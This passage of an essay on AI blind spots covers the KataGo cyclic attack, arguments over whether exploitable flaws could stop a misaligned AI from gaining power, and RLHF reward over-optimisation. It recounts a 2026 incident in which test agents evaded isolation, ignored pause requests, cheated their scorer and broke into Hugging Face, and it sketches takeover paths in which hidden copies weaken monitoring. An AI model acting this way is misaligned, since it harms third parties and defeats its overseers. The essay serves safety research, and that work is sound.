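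Another commenter gave the strongest defence of the broader claims. Many people who worry about misaligned AI expect competence to carry over to new situations better than good aims do. A system that kept its competence but not its good aims should fail consistently, because it would pursue the wrong thing. The commenter's example was a program trained to collect a coin in a video game, which learned to travel to the right instead. If failures are mostly inconsistent, that is weak evidence against this expectation, as the commenter acknowledged. It would not reveal a system that behaves well during tests and pursues other aims later.

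### Errors an opponent can plan around

The same split helps explain why KataGo is so easy to exploit. Imagine two programs that each have 50 turns in which to notice that a ring is in danger, and suppose that noticing once is enough to save it. Both overlook the danger on 90% of their turns on average. The first program's errors are random, so each turn is a fresh chance to notice. The probability that it never does is

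$$0.9^{50}\approx 0.005$$

and the trap works about once in 200 games. The second program's errors are systematic. It misjudges nine rings out of ten on every turn and judges the tenth correctly from the start, so the trap works in 90% of games.

KataGo is much more like the second program. In the game against the adversary described earlier, KataGo had more than 50 turns between the start of the encirclement and the loss of the ring, and could have saved the ring on any of them. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. If we treat each game as a test that KataGo should pass, its error of 0.973 consists of a squared bias of about 0.947 and a variance of about 0.026, so about 97% of the error is systematic. At ten million visits, where the adversary won 72% of 50 games, the systematic share is about 72%. These figures are rough, partly because the adversary's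 own mistakes cause some of the variation.

Opponents can also exploit random errors. If a program has a 1% chance of blundering on each move, prolonging a game by 100 moves gives it a 63% chance of at least one more blunder. The opponent cannot know when the blunder will come or what it will be, so they must keep the game close until then and be good enough to take advantage of it. Against a systematic error, the opponent can prepare a single plan and needs far less general skill. The cyclic adversary can therefore beat KataGo while losing to human novices.

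When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging in KataGo's search has the same limit, because all the evaluations come from one network.

The adversary also relies on how KataGo in particular plays, which is one reason it does worse against other programs. An experienced Go player noted in the discussion of the essay by Gleave and colleagues that the adversary gives KataGo chances to escape even after reaching a winning position, apparently because it has learned that KataGo is unlikely to take them. Human attackers usually close off such escapes, so their plans depend less on how one program plays.

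Varying how a program plays could make an attack harder, but the program would still misjudge the ring. Someone who understood the weakness could adapt, as Pelrine did against Leela Zero.

### Why a false belief is different from a money pump

The money pump is a well-known argument in philosophy and economics that inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap to something they prefer. They start with an apple and pay to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. They now have the apple they started with and three cents less, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

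The usual conclusion is that a rational agent's preferences should not be circular. Some writers on AI go further and argue that capable systems will tend to develop consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones waste resources. A common objection is that the victim could foresee the whole series of trades and refuse the first.

The cyclic attack resembles a money pump in that every step looks good to the victim but the end result is bad. In the money pump, however, the fault is in the victim's preferences. The person with the fruit can be right about everything, including what they own, what each swap costs and what they prefer, so correcting their beliefs would not help.

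KataGo's preferences are simple and consistent, since it always ranks a win above a loss. It leaves the ring alone because it wrongly estimates that the ring is safe. With a correct estimate, it would defend the ring without any change in its aims. The attack is more like selling someone a fake painting than leading them through a circle of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences. A buyer with consistent preferences can still pay too much for a fake because the seller knows something they don't.

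In Go, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. This circle is less like a money pump than it can appear, because it is in the results among three players, whereas a money pump exploits a circle in one agent's preferences. Three players can produce such results even if they all have the same perfectly consistent wish to win.

Beliefs can also be inconsistent with each other, which allows something much closer to a money pump. Leela Chess Zero sometimes evaluates a chess position and its mirror image very differently. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if White has a winning position, and Leela values it at 60 cents for one board and 40 cents for the other. A trader could buy the 40-cent ticket from Leela and sell it the 60-cent one, for a certain profit of 20 cents. The trader would need to know only that both tickets must pay the same, not who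 was winning.

The cyclic attack does not require such a contradiction. A program could assign perfectly consistent probabilities to every position, misjudge every ring, and lose just as often. Making its preferences or probabilities more consistent would protect it only if this also made it judge rings more accurately.

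## Would blind spots stop a misaligned system from gaining power?

A misaligned system is an AI system that competently pursues aims its developers and users do not want. Many researchers worry that such a system would try to gain power, because money, computers and influence help with almost any aim. They also worry that people could not resist a system much more capable than they are. But KataGo, which normally outplays every human at Go, loses to an amateur who knows about its blind spot, so perhaps people could also beat a misaligned system by exploiting its blind spots.

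Written out in full, the hopeful argument has four premises:

1. To gain power against resistance, a system has to win a contest with people who are trying to stop it.
2. Highly capable systems keep blind spots in contests.
3. The system's opponents will find its blind spots in time to use them.
4. One failure can undo the whole plan.

Therefore, a misaligned system that people resist will probably fail to gain power.

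People discussing the Go result have mostly argued for or against parts of this. One commenter on the essay by Gleave and colleagues wrote that Go programs had seemed unbeatable by humans at Go, as a future general AI is expected to be in the real world. The commenter took an amateur's wins against them as a sign that AI progress would soon stall. That forecast has been wrong so far, and the commenter did not claim that a misaligned system would fail. Another commenter replied that the result was bad news for safety, because the weakness was so hard to find and so easy to use once found.

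Before the Go result, Casper (2020) proposed in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a superintelligent system may have a lasting flaw in its reasoning that leads it to make obviously bad choices in certain situations. He calls such a flaw an Achilles heel if design or training can introduce it and if it causes failures in rare situations while hardly affecting performance elsewhere.

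One of his examples is a game with two boxes. Before each round, a predictor who has the agent's source code forecasts which box it will choose. The predictor puts a loss of one dollar in that box and a gain of three dollars in the other. Suppose that the agent follows causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes. Its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. If it gives a probability of *x* to the three dollars being in box A, it values the boxes at

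$$V_A = 3x-(1-x) = 4x-1,\qquad V_B = 3(1-x)-x = 3-4x$$

These values always add up to two dollars, so at least one box seems to be worth a dollar or more. The agent therefore keeps playing and loses a dollar every round.

Like KataGo with its ring, this agent is confident and loses repeatedly, but the predictor can exploit it only by knowing how it will choose. Casper also argues only that high capability does not rule out such flaws, not that every capable system has them, which is a weaker claim than the hopeful argument needs. Since an Achilles heel seldom matters in ordinary situations, a system with one could gain a lot of power before anyone exposed the flaw.

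### How much is gaining power like playing Go?

Go suits an attacker who knows about a blind spot because KataGo has to respond to whatever its opponent does on the board. It cannot refuse the game or move to a board where rings are less likely to form.

A system seeking power would have more choice than a game-playing system over which tasks and opponents it takes on. If it wrote excellent software but was bad at telling when a negotiator was bluffing, it could earn money from software and avoid negotiations. It could also stay away from the people best prepared to resist it, or wait until they were busy.

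Choosing familiar situations protects a system only against weaknesses it has detected. KataGo would choose a position with a doomed ring because it rates the ring as safe. A system could detect such a weakness from its own defeats, but a blind spot that rarely matters in ordinary use causes few defeats.

A system can hedge without knowing which of its judgments are wrong. It could keep money and computers in reserve, or follow several plans that depend on different judgments. KataGo can't do this because it plays on a single board, where the capture of a large ring usually decides the game. Most setbacks outside games are less final. A system could also have a separately trained program check its decisions, but that program might share its blind spots. Leela Zero and the transformer both misjudge rings as KataGo does, so neither would have been a reliable check on it.

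People may also give a system power without a contest. Companies already let AI agents write code and operate computers because the agents are useful. If nobody suspects that a system has unwanted aims, nobody resists it or looks for its blind spots.

### Would the opponents know about the blind spot?

KataGo's blind spot went unnoticed through years of public use, and the team that found it had to train an adversary to do so.

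A commenter on the essay by Gleave and colleagues thought people could have found the flaw without a computer. A group of players might have listed large rings among their thousand best ideas for confusing the program, and 100 good players each testing one idea a week would get through the list in ten weeks. The commenter who had called the result bad news replied that enthusiasts had already had years to try. This second commenter argued that people tend to notice and miss the same flaws, which is why automated tests still find errors in software that experts have reviewed for decades.

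Both arguments concern a program that people could study for as long as they liked, but opponents of a misaligned system might have little time and no copy of it to practise on.

The second commenter also suggested that blind spots may never disappear but may become harder to find as networks grow. Go networks have roughly 100 million parameters, and the commenter's rough guess, based on theoretical work on image recognition, was that removing most such weaknesses might take about a thousand times as many. However, larger models were not reliably harder to fool in the language model experiments described earlier. If the commenter is right, the hopeful argument would fail even if capable systems kept their blind spots, because opponents would not find them in time.

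A system may also change during the contest. The same commenter expected a misaligned system to train larger successors regularly, which would make it mostly immune to old exploits, while the well-behaved systems that people rely on would stay fixed and vulnerable. KataGo's history supports part of this, since retraining stopped each known attack but not the next one. Opponents of a changing system would therefore have to keep searching for new exploits, and they might not keep up. If the system also learned from its defeats and changed its play after the first loss, an attacker might win only once.

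Publishing a blind spot also helps developers remove it. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter noted that researchers had found a way to detect and remove a weakness that humans could exploit, and added sarcastically, "We wouldn't want our Death Stars to have vulnerable exhaust ports." In *Star Wars*, a small group of rebels uses such a port to destroy the Death Star, an enormous weapon. If the commenter is right, research that makes today's systems more reliable could deprive people of an advantage later. The experiments with KataGo suggest that the loss would be limited, since the repairs made to KataGo did not remove the whole class of errors.

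Finally, people's own defences have blind spots. Gleave and colleagues note that developers often use one AI system to score or supervise another. If the supervising system has a blind spot, the other can earn high scores by exploiting it instead of doing what people want. A commenter on their essay doubted that this was serious, because human feedback would correct each exploit as it appeared, and the main drawback would be needing more feedback. Gleave largely agreed for ordinary training but thought human feedback would fail when the work became too complex for people to judge. A blind spot in the supervising system would then help a misaligned system.

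### A plan with twenty contested steps

Even if a system is strong at every step, it may fail over a long plan. Suppose that gaining power takes 20 steps that opponents contest, that the system has a 5% chance of failing at each, and that any failure ends the attempt. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing the plan is

$$s = 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

This seems to support the hopeful argument, because a system that wins 95% of its contests would still fail nearly two times out of three. But the system may be able to try again. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

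$$1-(1-0.36)^5 \approx 0.89$$

Copies of the system could make these attempts at the same time, or one system could make them one after another.

Further attempts add much less if all the failures have one cause and the opponents know it. Let *k* be the probability that the opponents know of a blind spot that can defeat the plan. If they do know, let *r* be the probability that they can steer any given attempt into it. The chance of at least one success in *m* attempts is then

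$$P_m=(1-k)\left[1-(1-s)^m\right]+k\left[1-\bigl(1-s(1-r)\bigr)^m\right]$$

The first part covers opponents who don't know about the blind spot, and the second covers opponents who do.

| What the opponents can do | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not know of a blind spot | 36% | 89% | over 99% |
| 50% chance that they know of one, and they can always reach it | 18% | 45% | 50% |
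| They know of one but can reach it only half the time | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| They know of one and can reach it 90% of the time | 4% | 17% | 52% |
| They know of one and can always reach it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rows both start at 18% but end far apart. In one case, the opponents either know about the blind spot or don't, and this is the same for every attempt. If they know, every attempt fails, so the system's chance of success can never exceed 50%. In the other case, the opponents know but their trap works only half the time, so each new attempt gives the system another chance to avoid it.

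If opponents could exploit a system's blind spot in 90% of its attempts to gain power, the system would still probably succeed at least once in 20 attempts. To stop a system that kept trying, opponents would need to exploit the blind spot almost every time or prevent further attempts. A single failure might be enough if it alerted people and they shut the system down. It would matter much less if the system were running on many computers or if people mistook the failure for an ordinary fault.

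The assumption that any failure ends the attempt also has a large effect. Suppose the system notices when a step fails and can retry it once. With independent errors, its chance of failing at a step falls from 5% to 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or 0.25%, and its chance of completing the plan rises to 95%. But if its errors are systematic, as KataGo's are with rings, the second try will usually repeat the mistake.

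The numbers in this model are invented. The steps of a real plan would vary widely in difficulty, and both the system and its opponents could learn from each attempt. The model still shows which assumptions the hopeful argument needs. A blind spot does not affect the result until somebody knows about it and can reach it.

### People have blind spots and hold power

People also make predictable mistakes, yet they run governments and armies. They keep spending money on failing projects because they have already spent so much, and they trust strangers who seem confident. Casinos and swindlers profit from these habits, and Casper notes that adversaries can exploit humans as well as machines.

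In 1941, Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union. The invasion took his forces by surprise, and they suffered enormous losses in the first months. His error was the kind an opponent could exploit, but he had vast territory, large reserves and powerful allies. The Soviet Union won the war, and he stayed in power until he died in 1953.

Examples like this show that someone can gain power despite an exploitable weakness. We can't use them to estimate how often such a weakness prevents it, because we remember rulers who survived their mistakes better than people whose mistakes stopped them early.

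The comparison with human rulers may also make AI systems look harder to exploit than they are. A ruler's rivals usually have the same human biases, so these give neither side much advantage. But an AI system may make mistakes that people don't make and can easily see, as a club player can see that a ring of stones is in danger. Rulers also have advisers who can correct them, although Stalin's advisers found this difficult, while a thousand copies of one AI system would probably all miss the same thing. Nobody could have rehearsed a deception a million times against an exact copy of Stalin, as the Go researchers did against KataGo.

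### What unevenly competent agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and that the tests ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, and most of them from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions.

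*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research.

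The agents were skilled but badly mistaken about their task. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. They then assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, but OpenAI says its version of the scorer did not. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had the right answers days before the attack, and it did not raise their scores.

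This was a systematic error in the sense of the previous section, since many agents shared the same false belief, and that belief led them to enter another company's systems. A system that misjudges its situation may do more damage than one that understands it, so a blind spot may not be the restraint that the hopeful argument assumes.

The agents also coordinated unevenly. Some interfered with others' work and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to join the attack because they considered it wrong. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A defender who knew how easily the agents accepted one another's instructions might have been able to mislead them.

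As a group, the agents still achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. The simple model's assumption that attempts are independent therefore did not hold. One agent's failure did the group little harm and could make the next agent more likely to succeed.

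OpenAI was poorly prepared to stop the agents. The company had systems that monitor a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July did not understand how important this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings. After the 5 July incident, OpenAI's security team closed one route to the internet and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board. By 8 July, the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board.

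Hugging Face did better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The company found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but saw no evidence that they had tampered with its public models. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model sorted the security signals, and the links between them revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries.

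According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, had reached the end of their runs, and because the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer. Nobody had stopped the agents by exploiting a known weakness.

OpenAI thinks its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. It estimates its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product reduced the agents' tendency to compromise computer systems, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. These figures are OpenAI's own, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them. OpenAI had also improved its monitors using what it learned from this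 incident, so they might do worse in an unfamiliar one. If the figures are roughly right, watching agents closely and limiting what they can do may be more useful than looking for a clever way to defeat them.

The incident is poor evidence about how a determined attempt to gain power would go. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and they put much more effort into deceiving the automatic scorer than into hiding from people. The defenders had never studied the agents' mistakes or practised against copies of them. The incident does show that agents with large gaps in their understanding can break into a real company's systems.

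Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from known cases of AI cheating six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that in another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. That group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company delegated more and more work to them. Governments and armies might eventually depend on the same systems.

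On this path, people would be unaware for a long time that they were in a contest, so they would have no reason to look for the agents' blind spots. Readers questioned how the agents would seize power, and one thought most of the obvious ways would not be available within six months. Cotra's six months referred to the hidden group, not to a takeover. Her "more than halfway" is an impression, not a measurement.

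In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, one model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If it were 30% and the attempts were independent, the model would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. In a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

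A model that succeeds in a simulation might still fail against people who had studied its mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving one team of defenders a copy of the model to practise against and comparing their results with those of an equally skilled team that had never seen it. The difference would show how much defenders gain, beyond ordinary security, from knowing a system's blind spots.

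## Could people use blind spots against a misaligned system?

KataGo's opponents had many advantages. For example, they could test a frozen copy of KataGo without limit, and it never learned from its defeats.

People facing a misaligned system would have only some of these advantages. Which ones they have would depend largely on whether the developer still has the system's weights, because anyone who has the weights can run a copy.

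| Advantage in the Go experiments | Developer has the weights | Developer does not |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy to test without limit | Yes | No, only a similar system |
| A clear measure of success | In some tests | Rarely |
| Computation worth 5% to 26% of the victim's training | Probably | Perhaps, for a government or large company |
| About a million trials | Yes, in simulation | No |
| A position the attacker can bring about | In tests, but not always in use | Only if the system has to respond |
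| A victim that neither notices nor learns | Yes, with a fresh copy each time | Probably not |

### If the developer still has the weights

The developer could start every test with a fresh copy that had no memory of earlier attacks, and could run many copies at once. A million one-hour tests would take 114 years if run one after another, but about four days on 10,000 copies.

The cost might be acceptable too. If finding an exploit took the same share of the training cost as it did in Go, it would cost $50 million to $260 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train, which a large AI company could pay. However, the share might be very different for a system that learned in another way.

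Success would be harder to define than it is in Go. A game of Go ends with a score, but a general-purpose system can fail in many ways, most of which would not help anyone stop it. If the developer searched for situations in which the system negotiates badly, the search would turn up ways to get a better price from the system, but these might be useless for stopping it from stealing money.

A developer that knew a system was misaligned and controlled every copy could just switch it off. Blind spots would be more useful earlier, for finding out whether the system was misaligned. A commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by FAR AI, suggested using them this way. For example, a system that had secretly broken into a server might have trouble hiding this from testers who could try many ways of getting it to reveal the break-in. The testers could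 then check what it told them by inspecting the server, which would give them a clear measure of success like the one the Go researchers had.

Adam Gleave agreed that weaknesses could be desirable in a system under test. But he expected that if robustness is achievable, very advanced systems will eventually make themselves robust. There might therefore be only a short period in which a system is dangerous enough to need such tests but cannot yet withstand them. He thought the tests could still give an early warning.

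### If the developer does not have the weights

A developer that loses control of a system may still have its weights and could search them for weaknesses. If the system copied itself to outside computers, for example, the developer would normally still have the original. But the original would become a worse guide to the escaped copy's weaknesses as the copy retrained itself or acquired new tools. People facing a system that someone else built might have no copy to search.

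People could still practise on a similar system. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker who cannot run the victim's network may succeed by training against one that resembles it. The cyclic adversary won only a few percent of its games against programs it had not trained against, but according to FAR AI's essay, Kellin Pelrine was frequently beating Leela Zero after just a few games of trial and error.

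Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may share many weaknesses. But Pelrine could lose his first games without serious consequences, and Leela Zero did not change between them. Against a misaligned system, each practice attempt would be a real encounter that might alert the system or teach it to resist the attack.

One commenter on the Go result thought an obvious lesson was never to give an adversary a simulator of yourself to train against. A misaligned system could follow the same advice by denying the people trying to stop it access to its current version.

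### What would a successful exploit achieve?

Losing a ring usually costs KataGo the game, but few contests outside games end so neatly.

In its essay, FAR AI considers the robustness problem solved once nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. This standard would allow attackers to permanently trick a system into giving them 10% more resources in a trade, or to divert most of its resources for a while. The essay is about systems that people want to protect, but the standard applies equally to a system they want to stop. People could exploit a misaligned system to get better trades or distract it for a week and still fail to stop it.

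The effect also depends on what the system does when it is confused. The essay's hypothetical example is a self-driving car whose training gives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Someone who puts up the stickers can delay the passengers but cannot make the car crash.

An armed drone could be much more dangerous. If a painted pattern stopped it from recognising a vehicle, it might not fire, or might attack something else nearby. The commenter who had suggested testing systems for secrets thought armies should probably already be considering camouflage that also confuses image-recognition software, but doubted that such tricks would defeat an army of robots.

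The most valuable exploit would make a misaligned system stop, reveal what it had done or give up its access to other computers. An exploit that only made the system unpredictable could leave people worse off, as the agents' confusion in the Hugging Face attack suggests.

A weakness found in tests may also be absent when people need to use it, because the system in use may have different instructions, tools and memories from the copy that was tested. In OpenAI's own tests, for example, agents were less likely to compromise computers when they ran with the instructions and software of the company's public product. A system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Neither problem arose with KataGo, because the same network played in the same way whether or not anyone was studying it.

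### When the evaluator is the victim

Training one AI system with scores from another comes much closer to the conditions that made the Go attack work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

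The reward model is frozen between updates, so it doesn't learn from its mistakes until people provide new comparisons. It has to score every answer it receives, and the main model gets a very large number of attempts. The main model therefore has nearly all the advantages of the Go adversary. It can exploit the reward model's mistakes without intending to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

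FAR AI's essay applies this concern to many ways of aligning AI, meaning making a system pursue the aims its developers want. It uses "main system" for the AI that acts in the world and "helper" for any AI that helps to train or check it. The essay rates how easily the main system could exploit the helper and how strongly training would encourage it to:

| Method | Ability to exploit | Incentive | Overall risk |
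|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for human judges | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, amplified by consulting copies | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing a trained model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective, but the essay gives reasons for them. Imitation is safer because the main system gets no reward for finding answers that a helper overrates. But imitation stops improving at roughly human performance.

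In the fourth method, a system that learned by imitation works on harder questions by giving parts of them to copies of itself. The system is well placed to identify questions that would confuse the copies, but it has a reason to avoid asking them.

An audit at the end of training does not directly reward the main system for fooling the audit. But companies will be reluctant to abandon an expensive model because it fails once. If they adjust the training and try again until the model passes, they may select a misaligned model that the audit fails to catch.

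The essay's main concern is that a capable system will acquire the wrong aims because an exploited helper rewarded them. It does not predict that the helper itself will cause a catastrophe. It gives only a 20% chance that robustness will be solved before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy), a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. These were personal estimates from early 2023, but they explain why FAR AI did not want to rely on making every helper robust.

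### Can human feedback correct the errors?

Ryan Greenblatt argued in online discussions with Gleave in 2023 that RLHF already copes well with an unreliable reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates long lists. The main model learns to fill its answers with lists, people mark them down, and the reward model learns from the new comparisons. The main model may then exploit another flaw, which people correct in the same way. The reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the main model currently gives, not about every possible answer.

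On this view, the reward model's blind spots mostly increase the amount of human feedback needed for training. Greenblatt saw little reason to expect that amount to become impractical. As far as he knew, larger models made better use of feedback, and companies had strong commercial reasons to improve this further. He also thought that if a model sometimes learned to exploit a flaw, it would probably become slightly less useful rather than dangerous.

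Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF. He agreed that the worst likely result was a model that kept moving from one flaw to the next and never became useful. But he thought the amount of extra feedback needed could be a serious problem. If people have to correct most flaws individually, the number of judgments might grow exponentially as the task gets harder, whereas a reward model that learned general lessons might need only a proportional increase. Deliberate adversarial training had not made other models robust, and he saw no reason to expect the accidental version in RLHF to do better.

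He expected the cost to rise when developers wanted a model to do things no human can do, because training would then have to teach new skills instead of drawing out skills the model had learned from human writing. One reply was that a model may already need superhuman abilities to predict human writing well, in which case a modest amount of feedback could still be enough.

Gleave and Greenblatt also disagreed about what a model learns before people correct it. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour could strengthen a part of the model that works against people's interests, and that later corrections might teach this part to hide instead of removing it. Greenblatt doubted that occasional exploitation would have such a large effect. Gleave later said this point was not central to his view.

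Gleave's more important objection was about work that people cannot judge. If reviewers do not understand a program the model wrote, they cannot correct the reward model when it scores the program too highly. Developers would then need other AI systems to help judge the work, and those systems could have blind spots of their own.

Greenblatt thought much the same argument for tolerance would apply to such arrangements. Gleave suggested this might work by having an AI judge learn to answer "I don't know" when given unfamiliar input, so that the developer could examine those cases more carefully. Recognising a strange case may be easier than judging it correctly, but researchers had not solved either problem.

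### How much do models exploit their evaluators?

When a developer optimises too strongly against a reward model, the reward keeps rising but the real quality of the answers stops improving or falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. The simplest experiments generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest reward. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in real quality then follows a curve of the form

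$$\text{gain}=a\sqrt{K}-bK$$

*K* measures how far the selection moves the answers from those the model would normally give, and it grows with the logarithm of *n*. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *K* = 6.25 and falls back to zero at *K* = 25. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that over-optimisation is remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

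In his exchange with Gleave, Greenblatt thought that Gleave's concern about ordinary RLHF should not apply to direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain in a less visible form, and later research supports him. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, models trained this way over-optimise in the same way, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data.

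Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much extra feedback helps. In their mathematical model, *M* comparisons can support a gain in real quality of at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here σ measures how much the quality of answers varies, and *p* reflects how often a comparison made for one question is useful for another. Once *K* exceeds log(*pM*), optimising further cannot raise this limit. To double the useful value of *K*, the developer has to square *pM*. If *p* were 1, that could mean increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million.

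They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Smaller reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's comparisons, then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest real quality followed the predicted curve closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some of the tests, so the exact formula is uncertain, but under either curve the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly.

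This is the kind of exponential growth that Gleave feared. However, the comparisons were all collected before optimisation began, whereas Greenblatt's argument depends on collecting new feedback on the model's latest answers. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about the quality of answers that weren't compared, but real reward models generalise to some extent.

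More direct evidence on Greenblatt's argument comes from research by Wolf and colleagues in 2025, which found that repeated rounds of RLHF reduce over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the one before. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, describe this result and add their own measurements. They trained language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of similar size, and used two larger reward models as the standard of real quality. They then calculated the share of the reward gain that had no matching gain in quality:

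$$\text{unsupported share}=1-\frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\text{gain in reward}}$$

By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%. In one run it rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. Quality levelled off but hardly fell, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that such models would only be less useful than they could have been.

But the models had some serious faults that the average score didn't show. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and the models trained with it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and one of the models trained with it left 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 21% before training. It usually explained how to look up the answer instead. People would easily notice that a model had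 stopped answering simple questions, but invented details about an obscure law would be harder to catch.

More comparisons made the reward models harder to exploit. When the researchers chose the best of 64 answers, the unsupported share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

They also tested something close to the frequent corrections Greenblatt had in mind. During training, they checked a random sample of answers against the more reliable standard and penalised those that the reward model had greatly overrated. Separate AI judges then compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before training.

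| Checks during training | Share of comparisons the trained model won |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers, heavy penalties | 67.2% |
| 20% of answers, penalties one-tenth as heavy | 71.4% |

Frequent, mild checks therefore worked better than rare, severe ones. The researchers think this is partly because a few very large penalties make training unstable. These results support Greenblatt's view that regular correction limits the damage, at least in small models. They do not answer Gleave's main objection, because the experiment had a reliable evaluator to supply the corrections, and developers may not have one for work that people cannot judge.

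### Planning for evaluators that fail

FAR AI favors fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some of the AI systems involved have exploitable weaknesses. Its essay compares this to computer security, where engineers fix flaws in programs but also limit what each program may do, so that a missed flaw causes less damage. For AI, this means keeping the main system and its helpers apart wherever possible. If a helper only tests the main system, the main system should not be able to query it, and the developer should not use the helper's results for training.

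A helper that supplies the training signal cannot be kept apart in this way, so the essay suggests putting less optimization pressure on it. Developers can start from a model that imitates people and limit how far later training moves it from there. RLHF already does this with a penalty that grows with *K*.

The essay also suggests returning the main system to an earlier version from time to time and retraining it with the latest helper. Gleave later described a stricter version, in which the developer trains the main model for a while, collects human judgments of its answers and uses them to update the reward model. The developer then discards that training and repeats it with the better reward model until people approve of the result. The final model should then rarely have received a reward for exploiting a flaw. This would require more feedback and computation than ordinary RLHF, and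 Greenblatt doubted that it would make a model much safer.

Another proposal is to use several different kinds of helpers, so that one can raise the alarm even if the main system fools the rest. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that people working on AI safety increasingly favour layered protection because every alignment technique can fail. They ask whether the techniques fail independently or in the same ways. If three independent checks each missed a problem 10% of the time, all three would miss it once in 1,000 cases. If they all missed the same 10% because of a shared blind spot, the second and third checks would add nothing.

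The evidence so far suggests that independence is hard to obtain. Several Go programs from different developers misjudge rings in the same way. Wang, Du and colleagues tried scoring each answer with two reward models from different model families and using the lower score. The model trained this way won 61.4% of its comparisons, a smaller share than with one reward model and no checks.

That result comes from only two training runs, and both reward models had learned from the same comparisons. Neither could check facts, so using both did not make up for that weakness. The experiment did not test FAR AI's earlier suggestion to combine more varied helpers, such as one that looks for inputs on which the main system fails and one that examines the main system's internal calculations.

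### Should developers repair every weakness?

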